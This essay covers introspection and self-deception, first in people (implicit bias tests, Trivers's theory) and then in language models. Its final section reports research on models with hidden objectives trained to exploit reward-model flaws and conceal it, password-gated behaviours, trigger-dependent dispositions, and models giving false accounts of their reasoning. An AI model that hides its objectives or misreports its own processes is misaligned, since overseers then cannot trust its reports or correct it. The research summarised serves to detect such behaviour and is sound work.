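An Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures how quickly people sort pictures and words. For example, a participant might press one key for white faces and pleasant words, and another for black faces and unpleasant words. The pairings then switch. If he is faster with the first pairings, researchers score this as a more favourable implicit attitude to white people. Psychologists often describe such attitudes as unconscious, partly because the scores don't match people's stated opinions very well.

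In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their scores on five of these tests before taking them, and the predictions were fairly accurate. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, combined 17 repetitions of the experiment and found an average correlation of 0.56 between a person's predictions and scores. The correlation was 0.61 in laboratories and 0.37 online. Hahn ran or closely supervised all 17, so a replication by an independent group would be more convincing.

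People might predict their own results on tests of bias by knowing which groups their society looks down on. Comparing their predictions with other people's can help rule that out. In *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022) found that people's predictions matched their own results on tests of gender stereotypes better than a randomly chosen participant's predictions did. General knowledge explained some, but not all, of their accuracy.

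The philosopher Jules Holroyd argues that people get this awareness from observing their own behaviour, not from introspection. *A Patchier Picture Still* objects that people can't observe how they will do on a test they haven't taken. This doesn't fully answer Holroyd, because they may have noticed how they behaved around the same groups in the past.

*Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* reports a more demanding test, in eight experiments with 6,794 people. The researchers created new attitudes and pushed people's implicit and stated attitudes in opposite directions, so that people who predicted their implicit attitudes from their stated ones would be wrong. On average, people's predictions followed their stated attitudes. Individuals' predictions were still related to their implicit attitudes, but much more strongly when the two kinds of attitude agreed (0.38) than when they differed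 (0.11). This is good evidence that people infer much of what they seem to know about their implicit attitudes, though the 0.11 could reflect a little introspection.

The two lines of research may not conflict as much as they seem to. A person may notice a twinge of unease when she sees a certain face, which would help her predict her scores for familiar groups, but an attitude that researchers created a few minutes earlier may not produce a noticeable feeling. Even with familiar groups, people's knowledge is limited. Goedderz (2023) notes that the people who correctly predicted the pattern of their scores also systematically underestimated and mislabelled the results. A man might know that he reacts better to one group than to another and still be surprised when his result is labelled a strong preference.

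### Hunger, attraction and the taste for salt

We can learn little about innate circuits from most of these experiments, because people learn to care about graduation rates and kitchens, and the position of a pair of stockings is a feature of the situation. Bad explanations of such choices support the claim about built-in values only by analogy, and accurate reports don't refute it. The woman who correctly reports a weight of 0.75 on size has said how much size matters to her, but not why a large home appeals to her.

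In *Awareness and Calibration*, about 100 people predicted how they would score on implicit tests of their reactions to baked goods, and their predictions correlated with their scores at 0.41 on average. This shows that people have some idea of which cakes and pastries attract them most, but not that they know how much of the attraction comes from sugar and how much from fat.

A 2025 study by Paul Eastwick and colleagues compared stated and revealed preferences for romantic partners among 10,358 people in 43 countries. Both men and women underestimated how much a partner's attractiveness mattered to them, women especially. Women also overestimated the importance of earning potential, while men underestimated it. If sexual attraction depends partly on innate circuits, people are somewhat wrong even about how much the output of those circuits affects their preferences. But people may also find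 someone attractive because they already like them. Nisbett and Wilson found that students liked a teacher's looks and accent better when he behaved warmly, and that students who saw him behave coldly thought his looks and accent had made them dislike him.

Doctors in the United States described a human case of salt hunger in 1940. A boy of three and a half craved salt so much that he ate it by the handful. His adrenal glands were failing, so his body kept losing sodium, and the salt had kept him alive. Neither he nor his parents knew this, and he died after a week on an ordinary hospital diet. The case shows that a drive can guide someone well even when nobody around him understands it. It is weaker evidence of the limits of introspection, because a child that young couldn't have explained sodium balance anyway.

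An experiment on ghrelin, a hormone the stomach releases when empty, avoids that problem. In 2001 Alison Wren and colleagues gave nine adults an infusion of ghrelin on one day and of salt water on another, without telling them which was which. The volunteers felt hungrier on the ghrelin day and ate 28% more at a buffet lunch. They could report their hunger, as Byrnes would expect and as Nisbett and Wilson would too. The researchers didn't ask them to explain it, so we don't know whether they would have attributed it to a light breakfast or to the appeal of the food. Asking both the volunteers and observers who had watched them eat for an explanation would apply Nisbett and Wilson's test to an innate drive.

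## Did evolution hide our motives, or never make them readable?

People can feel hungry without knowing about ghrelin, and they often explain a choice without mentioning what caused it. Evolution could have produced these gaps in several ways. It may have hidden some motives because people are more convincing when they don't know their own motives. Self-knowledge may also have been too little use for natural selection to build it. Or people may have evolved the ability to explain themselves mainly because it helped them justify their actions, in which case it mattered more that others accepted their explanations than that the explanations were true.

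### Functions are not hidden motives

A trait's evolutionary function is the effect that led natural selection to favour it. A motive is a state of mind that moves someone to act. Parental love evolved because parents who loved their children left more surviving descendants, who inherited their genes. But a mother who sits up with a sick child wants the child to get better, and has no concealed wish to spread her genes. Couples who conceive with a donated egg usually love the child anyway, and few men volunteer as sperm donors, although donating would spread their genes with very little effort.

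In 1992 Tooby and Cosmides made this point by calling organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Natural selection built circuits that spread genes in the past, and animals act on those circuits whether or not doing so still spreads genes. For example, the function of the boy's salt craving was to replace lost sodium, but he wanted salt and wasn't hiding a wish for sodium from himself or anyone else.

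Suppose a man gives a large sum to a hospital and says he wants to help the patients. Generosity may have evolved partly because generous people gained allies, and he may have an innate circuit that makes admiration rewarding. He could be unaware of both without being wrong about why he gave. But if he wouldn't have given the money anonymously, he also had a motive he left out.

Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson argue in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) that people have many hidden motives. For example, they think people buy medicine partly to show that they care about each other. They cite an American experiment from the 1970s that gave some families free health care and made others pay part of the cost. The families with free care used a lot more of it but were not much healthier on average. This suggests that the extra care did little good, but the families may have used it because they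 believed it would help. To find a hidden motive, researchers would have to show that people want less medicine when nobody will notice the caring.

### How self-deception might help a liar

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1976 that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. A man selling a car that he suspects has a failing gearbox may give himself away if he knowingly lies about it. Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves* describes three signs that Trivers thought a buyer might notice. The seller may be nervous about getting caught, seem rehearsed because he is trying not to look nervous, and struggle to invent a story while suppressing the truth. If he has convinced himself that the gearbox is fine, he will show none of these signs.

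In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) added that a buyer who discovers the fault may punish an honest mistake less than a lie. People can also gain socially from overconfidence, even when they aren't telling a particular lie.

A seller who has deceived himself about the car is in danger of driving it to the airport himself. Von Hippel and Trivers suggest that a self-deceiver can keep the truth in unconscious memories or attitudes while consciously believing something else. The psychologist Robert Kurzban gives a similar account in *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010). He says the part of the mind that talks to other people is like a government's press secretary, who can defend a policy more sincerely if nobody has told her the real reason for it.

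Kurzban's press secretary comparison fits Byrnes's picture of the brain well, but it also shows why concealment is hard to establish. A press secretary may not know something because someone hid it from her or because nobody had a reason to tell her, and she would say the same things in either case.

### Do people convince themselves first?

Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested Trivers's idea in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). They gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test and put them in groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers, face to face, that they had done well. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated the chance that their score was in the top two of their group. Their estimate could win them €3, under a rule that made honesty the best strategy.

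Those who expected to persuade someone gave an average estimate of 62.0%, compared with 57.8% for the others. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it wasn't significant when the researchers left out one unusually pessimistic person. But a follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, gave participants a 30-question general-knowledge test. Some participants first estimated their scores, with a bonus for accuracy. Others made their estimates after writing an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well. They also guessed what percentage of the other participants they had beaten.

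| Experiment | Participants | Extra confidence of those with a reason to persuade | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence test | 288 | 4.2 percentage points | Barely |
| Intelligence test, follow-up | 400 | 6.4 percentage points | Yes |
| General knowledge, online | 600 | 3.1 percentage points | Yes |
| General knowledge, laboratory | 100 | 6.8 percentage points | No |

The first two rows show the estimated chance of being in the top two, and the others show the estimated percentage of people beaten. In the laboratory, Soldà and colleagues did find a significant difference in how much people overestimated their test scores. The essay writers overestimated theirs by 2.8 questions more than the others did. But they had also scored 1.1 questions lower on the test, which they took before they knew about the essay, so part of the 2.8-question gap is probably luck.

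All four experiments point in the same direction, which is fairly good evidence that a reason to persuade makes people slightly more confident. The Munich experiments fit Trivers's theory best because people became more confident before they had argued for anything. The essay writers, by contrast, might have convinced themselves while writing, as people sometimes do when they look for arguments on one side.

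Some participants in the general-knowledge experiments could choose ten of their answers to check. In the online version, 80% of the answers that essay writers checked were correct, compared with 67% for people who were trying to be accurate. About 80% of all the participants' answers were correct, so the essay writers had checked a fairly typical set rather than seeking good news, while the others had concentrated on answers they were more likely to have got wrong. In the laboratory version, the students who wrote essays did choose flattering questions, and the share of correct answers among those they checked was 12 percentage points above their overall share. Soldà and colleagues expected that choosing which answers to check would make the essay writers even more overconfident, but found no clear evidence that it did.

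Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, studied beliefs about someone else. About 300 people watched short videos of a man called Mark, who behaved well in some and badly in others, and could stop whenever they liked. The researchers offered some of them a bonus for writing a convincing essay that presented Mark as likable, and others for one that presented him as unlikable. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, people who had to make him seem likable stopped sooner if the pleasant videos came first. They then had a better opinion of Mark, and other participants found their essays more convincing. People who had to make him seem unlikable stopped sooner if the unpleasant videos came first, and then had a worse opinion of him.

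Experienced debaters also persuade themselves. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international competitions that assign debaters to one side at random. The debaters' beliefs about the facts shifted towards their assigned side, and they became more confident in that side's position. Their earlier opinions can't explain the shift, because the assignment was random. The effects were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but they persisted after debaters had heard both sides for an hour and when the payment for accuracy was ten times larger.

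### Does the extra confidence pay?

Trivers's theory also depends on overconfidence making people more persuasive. To test this, the Munich researchers showed each contestant a coloured ball before the interviews. For contestants in the top two, the ball came from an urn with 15 black balls and 5 red ones. For the rest, it came from an urn with 5 black balls and 15 red ones. On average, a quarter of contestants would therefore get a misleading signal, which changed their confidence by chance.

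Each contestant then told an interviewer, in a single sentence, how likely they thought they were to be in the top two. Contestants with a black ball got ratings about 6 percentage points higher than equally successful contestants with a red one. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the rating by an estimated 0.32 points. About half of this effect came from the number the contestant said, and the rest from something else, such as tone or expression.

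Combining the two parts of the experiment gives a rough idea of what self-deception would be worth:

4.2 points of extra confidence × 0.32 ≈ 1.3 points on the interviewer's rating

If the extra confidence raised a contestant's chance of winning the €15 by the same 1.3 percentage points, it would be worth about 20 cents. It would also make the private estimate less accurate. A contestant whose real chance of being in the top two was 50% would lose about 1 cent on average by saying 62% instead of 58%. Overconfidence therefore probably paid in this experiment, but mainly because being wrong cost so little. We can't tell from this result whether it helped people whose mistakes could get them killed.

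The general-knowledge experiments provide mixed evidence on persuasion. Reviewers of the online essays guessed scores about half a question higher for people who had written their essays first. When Soldà and colleagues compared these guesses with the real scores, the difference was no longer significant, and neither difference was significant in the laboratory. They still conclude from further statistical analysis that the added confidence made people more persuasive.

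Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. In a 2014 study by Lamba and Nityananda, students predicted the marks that they and the other members of their tutorial group would get on their next assignment. Classmates tended to overrate the students who overrated themselves. Those students' confidence may have misled the others, but a student who speaks fluently in class could also give everyone, including herself, too high an opinion of her work.

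### Is a biased belief self-deception?

None of these experiments shows that people knew the truth at some level. A contestant who said 62% may have had no other estimate in her mind. In *Self-deception*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (2011) thinks people deceive themselves when they act in ways that keep them uninformed about something unwelcome, but that selecting evidence in a biased way is only "self-bias".

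Philosophers have argued about self-deception for decades, because it seems impossible if it works like deceiving someone else. The same person would have to know the truth as the deceiver and not know it as the victim. She also couldn't easily fall for a trick she knows she is playing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two main responses. Some philosophers keep the comparison with deceiving another person, but separate the deceiver from the victim in time. For example, an official might forge her diary to hide a crime, forget doing so, and later believe what it says. Others divide the mind into parts, so that one part can deceive another.

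Alfred Mele argues that self-deception requires neither an intention to deceive nor two contradictory beliefs. It is enough that a desire leads someone to treat the evidence unfairly and so to form a false belief that the evidence as a whole counts against. Critics reply that this leaves out the inner conflict. For example, a student may insist that she is doing well in biology while never looking at her test results and hurrying away from her teacher. They think she must know the truth to behave like this. Mele answers that she only needs to suspect that she is doing badly.

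The label matters little to the first part of Trivers's theory, since a seller who sincerely believes in his car won't look like a liar, whatever the source of his belief. Eric Funkhouser objects that keeping the truth in the unconscious might produce new signs of lying, so simple delusion would work better. But a deluded seller no longer has the information that could keep him from driving the car.

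This difference affects how a person could learn her true motive. If her mind stores the motive but keeps it out of consciousness, she might recover it with the right questions or enough honesty. If biased reasoning has only produced a false belief, there is no stored record of the motive to recover, and she would have to re-examine the evidence to work it out.

A 2008 experiment by Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno bears on whether people keep such a record. Participants judged it fairer to take an easy task and leave a tedious one for someone else when they did this themselves than when they saw another person do it. The difference disappeared when they had to remember a string of digits while judging. Von Hippel and Trivers would expect this if people knew they had been unfair and needed mental effort to hide it from themselves. But remembering the digits may also have kept participants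 from thinking of an excuse, and people can make excuses without a hidden belief that they did wrong.

### Could self-deception be a side effect?

Self-deceivers stay in bad relationships, start fights they can't win, and ignore problems that they could fix. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen, in *Finite Rational Self-Deceivers*, doubts that natural selection favoured the ability to do this. He argues that it is a by-product of other features, all of which are useful:

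1. Evidence that a desire will go unsatisfied feels unpleasant, which prompts people to do something about it.
2. People can choose which evidence to attend to, since nobody can consider everything at once.
3. People tend to avoid discomfort, which often keeps them out of danger.
4. The mind organizes its evidence, so people can search through it.

One of his examples is a man who dropped out of college and wants to believe his job prospects are still good. He has seen statistics that suggest otherwise, but thinking about them is unpleasant, so his attention moves to the few encouraging facts he knows. Eventually he believes what he wanted to believe, even though nothing in this process evolved to mislead him or anyone else.

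If this is right, people should deceive themselves even when they have nobody to persuade. In Munich, exactly half of the participants had to be in the top two of their groups, so accurate estimates would have averaged about 50%. People who knew nothing about the interviews averaged 7.8 percentage points above that, and expecting to persuade someone added only 4.2 more. Trivers could reply that people have to impress others so often that overconfidence is worth having all the time. This is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to distinguish from Van Leeuwen's.

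Steven Pinker (2011), in *Representations and decision rules in the theory of self-deception*, accepts that self-deception can be useful for fooling other people, but not for motivating oneself. Suppose an animal does best by fighting whenever it has at least a 40% chance of winning, but it now fights only when its chance is at least 50%. Evolution could make it overestimate its chances by 10 percentage points, or lower the threshold to 40%. Lowering the threshold produces the same fights without distorting the estimate, which the animal may need for other decisions. Self-deception can still be useful when there is an audience, because other people can respond to signs of what someone believes.

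People may not notice those signs, though. The psychologist Aldert Vrij (2011) objects that people are poor lie detectors, which makes it less useful for a liar to believe his own story. In a large 2006 review, people distinguished lies from truths about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Von Hippel and Trivers think such experiments underestimate how well people detect lies in everyday life, where they usually deal with acquaintances and can ask questions. Vrij finds their reasons unconvincing, and he also points out that someone who believes his own story isn't lying.

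The Munich researchers gave some interviewers a three-minute lesson in spotting lies. If self-deception protects people from detection, private confidence should have helped contestants more with these interviewers than with untrained ones. It had no clear effect on the trained interviewers' ratings, but contestants who really were in the top two were rated higher. This would count against Trivers's theory, but a fault in the randomization meant that very few of the contestants they rated had received misleading signals, so the researchers put little weight on the result.

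Confidence can also persuade people who aren't looking for lies. An interviewer who hears one contestant say 80% and another say 60% may reasonably rate the first higher. A contestant could exploit this by stating a higher number than she believed, without deceiving herself. Private confidence also had an effect beyond that of the stated number. This is better evidence for Trivers, but the effect could occur even if she had hidden nothing from herself.

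### Was self-knowledge worth having?

The second explanation is that introspective access is poor because evolution had too little reason to provide it, which requires no deception. A brain would need extra connections to carry information about how an innate circuit works to the learning system, which would then have to learn what the signals meant. Natural selection would favour this only if the information led to better decisions. Hunger is enough to get a person to eat. Our ancestors had no diet plans or blood tests, so knowing their leptin levels as well would probably have done little for them.

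This explanation works well for the rules of innate circuits because people can't observe many processes that they have no reason to hide. Nobody would think less of a man for how his visual system compares two lines or how his brain orders adjectives, yet he can't observe either process, and concealment doesn't explain why. Concealment is also unlikely to be the original reason that people can't read the steering system. If Byrnes is right that the earliest vertebrates already had both the learning and steering systems, the separation between them is far older than language and any need to explain one's motives.

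The weakness of this explanation is that one can always say a missing ability wasn't worth having. To be testable, it has to predict where self-knowledge should be good. It might predict that people know most about their own priorities when that knowledge helps them plan or get others to choose for them. People reported their reasons for choosing homes quite accurately, which fits that prediction. But parents were no better than other people at reporting what mattered to them in a school, although they have more use for the knowledge.

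### Reasons as justifications

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that people give reasons mainly to justify themselves and to judge other people's justifications. Reasons also help people coordinate. If a woman says she is missing a party because she has to work, her friends will invite her to the next one and expect her to come. Her reason has to be acceptable and a fair guide to what she will do, but it doesn't have to be what caused her decision. Cushman argues that inventing reasons improves a person's own later choices, whereas Mercier and Sperber put more weight on its effect on others.

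But if the woman keeps blaming her work and her friends keep seeing her in the pub, they will stop believing her. People's explanations should therefore be more accurate when others can easily check them.

In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, including Mercier, tested a related prediction, that people examine their own arguments less critically than other people's. Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers. Later they judged explanations presented as other people's, one of which was really their own. More than half of those who didn't recognize their own explanation rejected it. This supports the idea that people put together reasons without checking them carefully, though the experiment tested arguments about logic problems, not reports of motives.

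The theory also offers a good explanation of why shoppers in the stockings experiment didn't mention the position of the pair they chose. Being on the right is a poor justification for calling a pair the best quality, compared with a finer knit. A theory of concealment does little to explain the omission, because shoppers had nothing shameful to hide in choosing the pair on the right.

### Are shameful motives harder to know?

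The three explanations make different predictions about which causes people will fail to report.

| Explanation | Where self-knowledge should be worst | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution favoured concealment | Motives that others would condemn | People know these as well as they know innocent motives |
| Access brought too little benefit | Processes that people couldn't have made better decisions by knowing about | Poor access where it would have been cheap and very useful |
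| Reports evolved to justify | Causes that make poor justifications, even innocent ones | People name the true cause when a false one would sound better |

These explanations can all be partly right. Natural selection might never have given people access to the rules of their innate circuits, and it might also have favoured biased beliefs about some of the motives those circuits produce. The experiments on overconfidence don't test this combination, because they measured what people thought of their abilities, not whether they knew their motives.

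A proper test would compare how well people can report a motive that others condemn with how well they can report an innocent one that affects their choices equally strongly. Researchers don't seem to have done this, but some existing results are relevant. People can predict their scores on implicit tests fairly well, so they have some awareness even of attitudes that many would condemn. When women reported their romantic preferences, they overstated the importance of money and understated the importance of looks. If people condemn marrying for money more than marrying for looks, this is the opposite of what we would expect if evolution hid the motives people condemn.

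A 1979 experiment comes closer to testing a motive that people condemn. Melvin Snyder and colleagues asked people to choose between two places to watch a film, one of which was next to a person with a disability. They were more likely to avoid that person when the two places showed different films, which gave them an excuse. This suggests that some people acted on a motive they wouldn't have wanted to admit. The experiment doesn't show whether they had also hidden it from themselves or would only have lied about it to the researchers.

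Psychologists have a way to tell these possibilities apart. In 1971 Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described attaching people to a fake machine and telling them it reveals their true attitudes. People then tend to admit to more prejudice than they do on an ordinary questionnaire, presumably because they expect the machine to expose a lie. Researchers could combine this method with the choice of films. If someone admitted only when attached to the machine that they had avoided the disabled person, they probably knew the motive all along and hid it only from other people.

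## Can a trained AI system report what its training built in?

Nobody can look up the rules in a person's hypothalamus and compare them with what she says about herself. Researchers can come much closer to making that comparison with a language model, because they can train something into the model and then ask the model about it.

Suppose developers reward a model for choosing gambles. Afterwards, the model might be able to report its disposition to take risks. It might also report the process behind a particular answer, such as how much weight it gave the size of the prize. Or it might report the reward rule, meaning what the developers' scoring program checked for during training. The reward rule is the closest counterpart to the rule of an innate circuit, but most experiments have tested reports of dispositions and processes.

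### Models that call themselves bold

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (gave them extra training) on examples of risky choices. The examples didn't include any statement that the models liked risk, but the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Other models that the researchers had trained to write code with security holes reported that their code was insecure.

These models had no record of their own choices to read when they answered, so they couldn't have inferred their dispositions from one. But Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, suggest another explanation. The text that models first learn from may already link insecure code with people who admit to writing it, so extra training on the code could make such admissions more likely as a side effect.

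*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) shows how little the training needs to change. The simplest kind of adapter, a small add-on to a network, was enough to produce this self-description. The researchers could also recover the full effect by adding one fixed list of numbers, *v*, to the network's activations:

new activations = original activations + *v*

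If *v* makes bold answers of every kind more likely, the model will choose more gambles and will also call itself bold. Training then causes a true report without the model having to examine how it chooses. Similarly, a person can correctly report that she is hungry without knowing the rule that makes her hungry.

A fixed push of this kind would be a poor way to produce behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites evidence that self-awareness does weaken when the behaviour depends on a trigger, such as a particular phrase. This is worrying for safety, because developers would especially like a model to report dispositions that stay hidden until triggered.

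### Macbeth buys a flat

A model has a fair chance of guessing a description as vague as "bold". *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could report something much more exact. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom bought one kind of thing. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each feature, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

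The training data included 50 choices by each character but not the weights. The researchers then used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights the models were using, and separately asked the models to state those weights. They also trained some models a second time, with the correct weights for half the characters as examples, and tested them on the other half.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
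|---|---|---|
| Random weights and the weights the model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights the model used and weights it reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in how to report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights the model used and weights reported by the original, untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The last row shows that common sense about flats and fridges can't explain the result. The models also reported their weights in a separate conversation from their choices, so they couldn't infer the weights from those choices. Still, the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights at a correlation of 0.54, and about 55% at 0.74.

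Training in how to report also helped with 100 new characters, for whom the models had learned no special preferences. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model can use general knowledge both to guess which cereal Jean Valjean would buy and to report why.

The best of these correlations are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found when people chose between homes. But models and people may not know their weights in the same way, because the people were reporting their own priorities, while the models may only have learned facts about Macbeth from his purchases. Plunkett and colleagues are agnostic about whether the models introspected. They note that the training that gave the models their preferences might also have taught them to describe those preferences correctly without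 introspecting.

### Would another model do as well?

AI researchers have adapted Nisbett and Wilson's test, using other models as the observers. They use it to check whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider lacks.

In *Looking Inward*, the best-known positive result, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the answer's second character. Each model predicted its own answers better than a different model trained on the same facts about it. But a model could do this by working out its answer internally and reading off the second character, which would require access to the answer but not to the process that produced it. Consistent with this, the models failed on some features of longer answers, which are harder to work out in advance. They also had no advantage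 in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them, which is closer to knowing what influences their answers.

Song and colleagues thought the comparison with other models was too easy to win, because a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. They tested 21 open models on grammar, including copies of the same model that differed only in their random starting numbers. For a pair such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", they measured a model's preference directly:

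preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

Researchers measured the probability a model gave to each sentence, then asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model had privileged access, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical copy. They didn't, and even within one model the correlation between answers and probabilities was never above 0.25. The models usually got the grammar right by both measures, so the result can't be explained only by a failure to understand the question. A simpler word-prediction test also showed no sign of privileged access.

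Models seem no better at reporting their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), they guessed it no better than chance, and no better than other models did. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes how a model that has just written a "crazy" sentence on request will generally report a high temperature, whatever the real setting. In Bem's terms, it seems to be observing its own behaviour and drawing the wrong conclusion about the setting.

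More recent studies reached different conclusions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, in every model family tested, a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer. But the other explanations came from unrelated families, so the objection about similarity applies here too. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used a stricter comparison, training two models on facts about themselves and about each other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Both models were small, so larger ones might do better.

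*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that a simple probe could match models' performance on the introspection tasks studied. The probe used only the numbers that encode the words of the question, before the model had processed them. A model that succeeds on such a task may therefore be responding to the question's wording. In October 2026, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* still described privileged access in models as a matter of debate.

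### Putting a thought into a network

Researchers can also rule out inference from text by changing something inside the model that doesn't appear in any text. Lindsey (2026) did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using Claude models from Anthropic, the AI company where he works. He recorded a model's activations when it was asked about a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average for other words to get the pattern for that word. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

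Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials when the injection was made at the strength and place in the network that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, so its true rate of false alarms is probably below 3%. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from seeing the word in its own output. Injections also didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

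This is better evidence of access to an internal state than any self-description, although the access was unreliable. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. He also warns that models may make up other details, such as how an injected thought feels. Injection is also an unnatural situation, so detecting an injected thought doesn't show that a model can detect the dispositions it acquired in training.

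Another of his experiments resembles the one in which people defended photographs they hadn't chosen. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally answered that it was an accident, but if he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, it said it had meant the word. So the model seems to check some record of its earlier activity, which the people given the wrong photograph mostly failed to do. The experiment also shows that a false record can make a model claim an intention it never had.

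In ordinary use, models can also give false accounts of how they reached an answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. It had probably learned this explanation from human writing. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly gave the reasons people usually give for choosing stockings.

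### Which internal states can a model put into words?

Part of the answer may be that only some of a network's activity is in a form the model can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for this reportable activity, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the pattern of activity that, on average across many texts, makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They then split the model's representations of various concepts into a part made of these patterns and a remainder.

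The sayable part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in a typical concept's representation, yet the model's reports depended on it almost entirely. The researchers asked the model to think of, say, a sport, and then swapped its choice for another one inside the network. The new choice was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the sayable part, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

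They also found that a model's reports can contradict its behaviour. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the sayable pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, but it wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The network evidently represented the language in more than one way, and didn't use the representation behind its report to write the Spanish text.

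Asking a model about information can also bring that information into the part of its activity that it can report. When the model continued a text with lines of even length, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no number for their length appeared in this part until someone asked how long the lines were. Similarly, a person asked about her breathing can attend to something she was doing automatically. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) makes a similar comparison, between brain activity that people can describe and the circuits that adjust their posture.

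This suggests that a model may be unable to report a disposition that has become automatic, because the behaviour no longer passes through the part that the model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their method finds only concepts that have a single-word name, and it sometimes produces lists of words that nobody can interpret, so the remaining 93% may include some things that a model could put into words.

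### Can a model name the rule that trained it?

A model has even less evidence about the reward rule. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training program uses the reward to adjust the network's connections, but the network doesn't receive the reward as an input. The network therefore has no counterpart to the pleasure a girl gets from cake.

The girl who ate only cake couldn't tell whether her innate circuit rewarded sugar or fat, and a trained model can face the same problem. Suppose one developer rewards a model for choosing the gamble, another rewards an identical model for choosing the largest possible prize, and the gamble always has the largest prize. If both training runs use the same random numbers, they will produce identical networks. Both networks will then give the same answer when asked what their training rewarded, although the true answers differ. Introspection can't reveal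 which rule the developer used, because nothing in either network depends on it.

A model could still report a rule badly when the rule is easier to identify. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes models that learned to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. Training on examples raised compliance from 4% to 90%, but the score for listing the forbidden ingredients fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Training with a reward produced the same compliance and an even lower score, 0.07. According to the paper, the reward taught the model to suppress the words themselves. Such a model can hardly list the ingredients it avoids, because it has learned not to use their names. It still had some access to the rule, though, since its reports were more accurate than a probe of its activations in another comparison.

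In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created a model that did have information about its reward. They trained it on documents describing flaws in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. One flaw described in the documents was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit the flaws and hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that tried to discover the model's objective succeeded. The team that failed could talk to the model but had no access to its training data or internal activity.

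Gurnee and colleagues later examined this model with their own method. They found the words "reward" and "bias" in the sayable part of its activity even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", and never found them in a similar model without the hidden objective. So the model probably didn't report its objective because it had been trained to conceal it, not because it had nothing to report. But the two words don't state the rule. The model had also read about the flaws, as a person might read about leptin in a textbook, so its knowledge of them didn't have to come from introspection.

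### Training models to report

If models describe themselves badly by default, developers can try to teach them to do it better. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) starts with many copies of one model and trains a different known behaviour into each, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only after a password. It then trains a single adapter that can be added to any of the copies to make it describe its own behaviour. The adapter is then tested on copies that were not used to train it. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that further training on pairs of better and worse answers can reduce the number of invented reports.

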